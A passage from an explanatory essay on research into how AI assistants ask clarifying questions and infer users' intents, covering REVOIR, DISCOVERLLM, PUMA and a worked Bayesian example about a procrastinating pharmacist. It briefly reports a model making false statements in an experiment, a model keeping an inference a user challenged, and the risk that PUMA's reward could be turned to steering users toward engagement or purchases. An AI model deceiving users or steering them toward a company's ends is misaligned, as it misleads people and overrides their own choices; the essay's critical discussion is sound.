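Asking helped greatly with the blocks but made results worse elsewhere, especially for Qwen. After the exchange, the models more often added goals that the person didn't have. The share of answers with such additions rose from 11% to 36% for Qwen and from 17% to 33% for Gemma. DeepSeek partly caused this by sometimes making false statements, such as that the robot's list of goals was complete. At other times it listed the hidden goals, so some of the improvement came from copying rather than inference.

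The experiment tested small open models on formal puzzles, and the results may not carry over to larger models. But its inclusion of unreliable answers is realistic. If a chatbot asked the pharmacist why she stops, she would say that she is lazy, and a model that accepted this as fact would do worse than if it had not asked.

A model's attempt to clarify a request can also fail before the user replies. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports two common failures in a model trained to ask questions: it answers its own question, or it restates the request without asking anything.

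### When a question isn't worth asking

The earlier calculation for "Should I quit my job?" weighed a question's benefit against the irritation it causes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that makes this comparison during a conversation. It writes several guesses about the user's intent in plain language and weights them by how well they fit what the user has said. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its reply would then be. With $b$ for its present beliefs and $b'$ for its beliefs after an answer, it asks only if

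$$E_{\text{answer}}\big[V_{\text{act}}(b')\big] - \text{cost of asking} \;>\; V_{\text{act}}(b).$$

The value of acting, $V_{\text{act}}$, can include the chance that the user corrects a wrong reply. If correcting a reply takes little effort, it's often better to answer before asking anything, because a corrected wrong answer gives the model as much information as a question would, and a right answer saves the user from having to answer one. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed simulated users to correct answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR on a small Llama model was the only method tested that needed fewer clarifications in total.

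On household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked roughly five times as many as REVOIR. When GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort was set above low, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

The case for answering first depends on the user noticing the mistake. Someone who gets cow's milk instead of oat milk will say so, but someone who gets a wrong but sensible explanation of their own behaviour may well accept it, as the Barnum effect predicts, and not correct it. Asking a clarifying question first is therefore especially valuable when people ask about themselves, although someone who wants comfort in a crisis may need a reply before any question.

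Users also differ in how much effort they will put into answering questions. *LHAW* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two prompts. One said it was working for a supervisor, and the other said its user was a very busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With the executive, it completed less (a score of 56.0% against 64.9%) but gained more from each question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) examines how to train assistants to work within the effort users choose to spend. Neither approach helps if the user doesn't know the answer.

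### Wishes that form during the conversation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DISCOVERLLM* that assistants should help people form their intents as well as state them. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft too formal and requests "a unique tone", but doesn't know which tone when asked. They realize that they want something restrained but still revealing only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

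To train a model for this, they built a simulated user whose wishes form a tree. A wish for a story with an animal might branch into a pet, and the pet into a cat that lives indoors. At the start, the simulated user knows only a few of the broadest wishes. It can discover a more specific wish only after discovering the one above it, and it can't ask for anything it hasn't discovered. If $I_t$ is the set of wishes discovered by turn $t$, those within reach are

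$$\mathcal{R}(I_t) = \{v : \text{parent}(v) \in I_t,\; v \notin I_t\}.$$

A reply can bring out a wish that is within reach by asking about it specifically or by including it in a draft. If the user wants the pet in a story to be a cat, asking "What kind of pet?" doesn't bring that out, but asking whether the pet should be a cat does, as does writing a story about a cat. Near misses, such as suggesting a dog, also help. After enough of them, the user begins to hint at the wish and can eventually state it.

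Each reply earns a point for every wish it brings out and loses up to a point for length. For a reply of $L$ tokens, the reward in most of the training was

$$R = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(1,\; 0.001 \times \max(0, L-250)\big).$$

A reply of 650 tokens that revealed two wishes would therefore earn $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$. Kim and colleagues had two GPT models talk to simulated users, kept the higher-scoring reply at each turn, and trained two small models on the results. They then trained Qwen3-8B further on the reward itself. The table shows its score for bringing out wishes within five turns, on a scale from 0 to 100.

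| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | Told to help users explore | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 35.2 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Articles | 40.7 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawings | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

The scores leave out wishes that every model or no model brought out, so they compare the models without measuring how much of a user's taste any of them found. The finished pieces improved less. When another model checked them against the users' most specific wishes, the trained model's pieces met 34% to 39% of those wishes, only two or three percentage points more than pieces from the model given only instructions.

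Untrained Qwen mostly kept revising one draft, while the trained version alternated between offering options and developing one of them. In one conversation about a fugitive who is secretly the company's chief executive, the trained version offered three directions, and the simulated user discovered that it wanted a cyberpunk setting with stolen technology. Models that relied on open questions did badly because the simulator's rules prevent its users from answering questions about wishes they haven't discovered. Real people, though, sometimes work out what they want because somebody asked. The trained Llama model kept its lead when Kim and colleagues changed the model behind the simulator, and also with a simulator from other researchers in which users knew what they wanted from the start.

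The study also had 75 real people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained version and 72% for the version given instructions. With roughly 25 people in each group, the gap between 84% and 80% is about one person. Some users of the trained version wrote that it "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or standardized. Feeling anticipated is weak evidence that the model inferred anything, for the same reasons that approving of a horoscope is weak evidence of its accuracy.

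### Can anyone infer an intent that doesn't exist yet?

Kim and colleagues derived each simulated user's tree of wishes from a finished story, article or drawing, so the wishes existed before the conversation began and the model only had to uncover them. They acknowledge that real users may instead form their intents during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

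Before someone has formed an intent, a model can at most predict a disposition, meaning what the person would recognize as right if they saw it. One test would be to vary the first draft the person sees. If the essay writer reached the same restrained tone whether that draft was emotional or formal, they probably already had that preference. If they settled near whichever version they read first, the preference came largely from the assistant. The essay can be good either way, but the claim that the model understood its user holds only in the first case.

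It hardly matters who thought of the cat in a story, but it matters a great deal when someone is deciding whether to do a doctorate, because they could leave a conversation with a firm wish that would have been different if the options had come in another order. Kim and colleagues also assume that people don't abandon a wish once they have discovered it. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal, but these were writing tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas people change their minds about careers over months.

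### Tracking a state that changes

Rather than a list of wishes, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, track a user's changing state of mind. Their system, PUMA, plays a counsellor who uses motivational interviewing, a method of helping people find their own reasons to change. It places the client in one of three stages: seeing no problem, acknowledging one, or preparing to act. Its model of the user has two parts:

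$$p(o_t, s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) = \underbrace{p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}_{\text{transition}}\; \underbrace{p(o_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{observation}}.$$

The transition part predicts how the client's state $s$ will change after the counsellor takes an action $a$, such as asking an open question. The observation part predicts what a client in that state would say, $o$. When the client speaks, the system combines the two predictions and gives more probability to states that were likely after the counsellor's action and that fit the client's words. For example, a client who acknowledges a problem is more likely to say "I suppose the smoke can't be good for her", so the system gives more probability to that stage.

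In theory, PUMA then chooses the action with the lowest value of

$$G(a) = E\big[H(s_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1}, a)\big] + E\big[-\log p_{\text{pref}}(o_{t+1})\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the client that would remain after the next reply. The second is lower when the expected reply is closer to what the system's designers want to hear. The equations describe PUMA's design more than its computation, which is done mostly through prompts. To select an action, PUMA shows a language model its notes and asks it to choose an action based on what it still needs to learn and what would move the client towards change.

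PUMA running on Qwen3-8B brought 75.9% of simulated clients to the stage of preparing to act, compared with 52% for the best rival. Removing its tracking of the client, its predictions or its method of choosing actions lowered this to between 55% and 62%. One simulated client was worried about an inhaler for a child called Sarah. For 20 turns, two rival systems kept asking how the client felt. PUMA asked what information would help, explained how inhalers work and then turned to smoking in the home. The client said they smoked only while Sarah was at school, and by the end asked for help quitting.

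Part of this success comes from the simulator, whose clients move forward when the counsellor mentions topics from their profile. The judge model rated PUMA's replies above those of the human counsellors in the original sessions (4.37 against 3.85 out of 5), which is a reason to doubt the judge. Luo and colleagues don't claim that the results show any clinical effect.

Tests on 133 transcripts of real counselling are more informative. PUMA correctly labelled clients as speaking for change, against it or neutrally 63.9% of the time, and correctly predicted the next label 53.2% of the time. A model four times as large with the conversation in its prompt scored 60.2% and 43.0%. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that always gives the most common label, so it's unclear how much either system learned about individual clients.

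Even a perfect version would represent only how ready someone is to change. The pharmacist and the designer could both be at the stage of acknowledging a problem and still have quite different theories about it. In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) proposes a user model that would keep several explicit hypotheses about what a person believes, feels and intends, each with a degree of confidence, and revise them as evidence arrives.

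In Gena's example, a robot checks on an elderly person who hesitates and doesn't mention their medicine. They may believe they have already taken it, they may have forgotten, or they may be avoiding the subject. Instead of recording "poor at taking medicine", the robot keeps all three possibilities open and asks, tentatively, whether the person has had today's dose yet. The formal version is

$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, E_t, s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(m_t, s_t, c_t),$$

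in which $m$ is the set of hypotheses, $E$ the evidence, $s$ the system's own state, $c$ the context and $a$ the action. Gena leaves open how to compute the update $U$ and the choice $\pi$, and reports no experiments. The proposal is a framework, and its value here is that "believes she has already taken it" is the kind of statement a model would need in order to represent somebody's reasoning.

### The pharmacist's question, turn by turn

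Suppose a model combined these ideas when the pharmacist asked, "Why do I keep putting off this application?" From her words alone, it might consider four explanations and weight them by how common they are. (All the numbers are invented, and real causes can overlap.)

| Explanation | From her question | After her first answer | After her second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is tired after work | 40% | 9% | 8% |
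| She is afraid of rejection | 30% | 39% | 12% |
| She doesn't want the place | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| She can't honestly write one part | 10% | 35% | 77% |

The model's first question is which parts of the form she has finished and where she stops. This is a better start than "Are you afraid of being rejected?", because most applicants could say yes to that. She answers that she did everything except the personal statement in one evening, and adds that she is just lazy and was the same about her last exams.

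Her answer contains two kinds of evidence. One is where she stops, which bears on the cause. If the chance of stopping only at the statement is 5%, 30%, 20% and 80% under the four explanations, Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting weight by its chance and rescales the results to total 100%. The last explanation gets $0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.08$ out of a total of 0.23, or 35%. Tiredness, which had the highest starting weight, drops to 9%.

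The model should treat her remark about laziness as evidence of how she is reasoning, not as a fact about her. It can check the remark against the rest of the form, because general laziness should have slowed her down there too. The exams remain an open question because the model knows nothing about them.

Fear of rejection and trouble with the statement are now almost equally likely, so the model's next question should distinguish between them. The question is whether she would send the form tonight if it had no personal statement. She says she would, and that she keeps deleting a sentence about her passion for research. If the chances of that answer under the four explanations are 30%, 10%, 5% and 70%, the probability of the fourth, trouble with the statement, rises to 77%.

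The model still can't tell why she is applying, so it asks what she would write if she could give her real reason. She says that she has to stop working nights before her daughter starts school. None of the four explanations included this. A system with a fixed list of hypotheses could not represent it, so a model needs to be able to add hypotheses as well as reweight them.

The reply can now say that her evening of work on the form doesn't fit the idea that she is lazy, and that she seems to stop where she would have to claim a feeling she doesn't have. It can suggest that she give an honest reason for doing research, if she has one, and consider daytime posts at her hospital for comparison. It should present the explanation as a guess and ask whether it fits. Asked the same first question, the designer would have described the page about his worst days and received a different reply.

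The likelihoods are the weak point, because a model would have to estimate them from what people in general write about procrastination and could be confidently wrong about her. Training on users' notes of their own thoughts, as in *ThoughtTrace*, might improve the estimates. None of the systems above was tested on people asking about their own motives.

### Who chooses the goal?

AI developers say they want models to look beyond the literal words of a request. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider the deeper goals behind a request and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but warns against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants. OpenAI similarly says in its Model Spec that a model should consider a user's underlying goals, ask for clarification where appropriate and not steer the user in pursuit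 of its own agenda. These are aims, however, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, models from both companies usually answered the vaguest requests without asking for clarification.

A system that can follow a person's reasoning can also exploit it. The second term in PUMA's formula rewards the client replies its designers prefer, which in the study were signs of readiness to change. A company could instead reward signs that the user will keep chatting or buy something, and leave the rest of the system as it is. The better the system predicted how its own replies would affect users, the better it would steer them. The study's designers had good intentions, but they still decided what the client should become ready to do.

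Asking questions creates a privacy problem too. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained to ask could collect personal information that a task doesn't need. Their training rewards only questions that uncover information the final answer requires. They also recommend that companies limit what a model may ask for, check questions on sensitive subjects and give users a clear way to decline. Gena also warns of over-interpretation, where a system acts on beliefs or emotions the person never expressed. The proposed remedies are to keep the uncertainty visible, revise cautiously, and tell users what the system has inferred and why, so they can challenge it.

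These safeguards are sensible but mostly untested. Kim and colleagues checked that their training hadn't made the models more willing to produce harmful content, but that check doesn't show whether the models push users towards particular wishes. A right to challenge an inference achieves little if the system keeps the inference anyway, as GPT-5.5 did with the "urban professional" in Sun and colleagues' pilot.

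If a model asks openly instead of inferring silently, people know what they have disclosed and can refuse. But the rule of asking only for what the answer requires is hard to apply when people ask about themselves. Nobody could have known in advance that an answer about a half-finished form would depend on when the pharmacist's daughter starts school.
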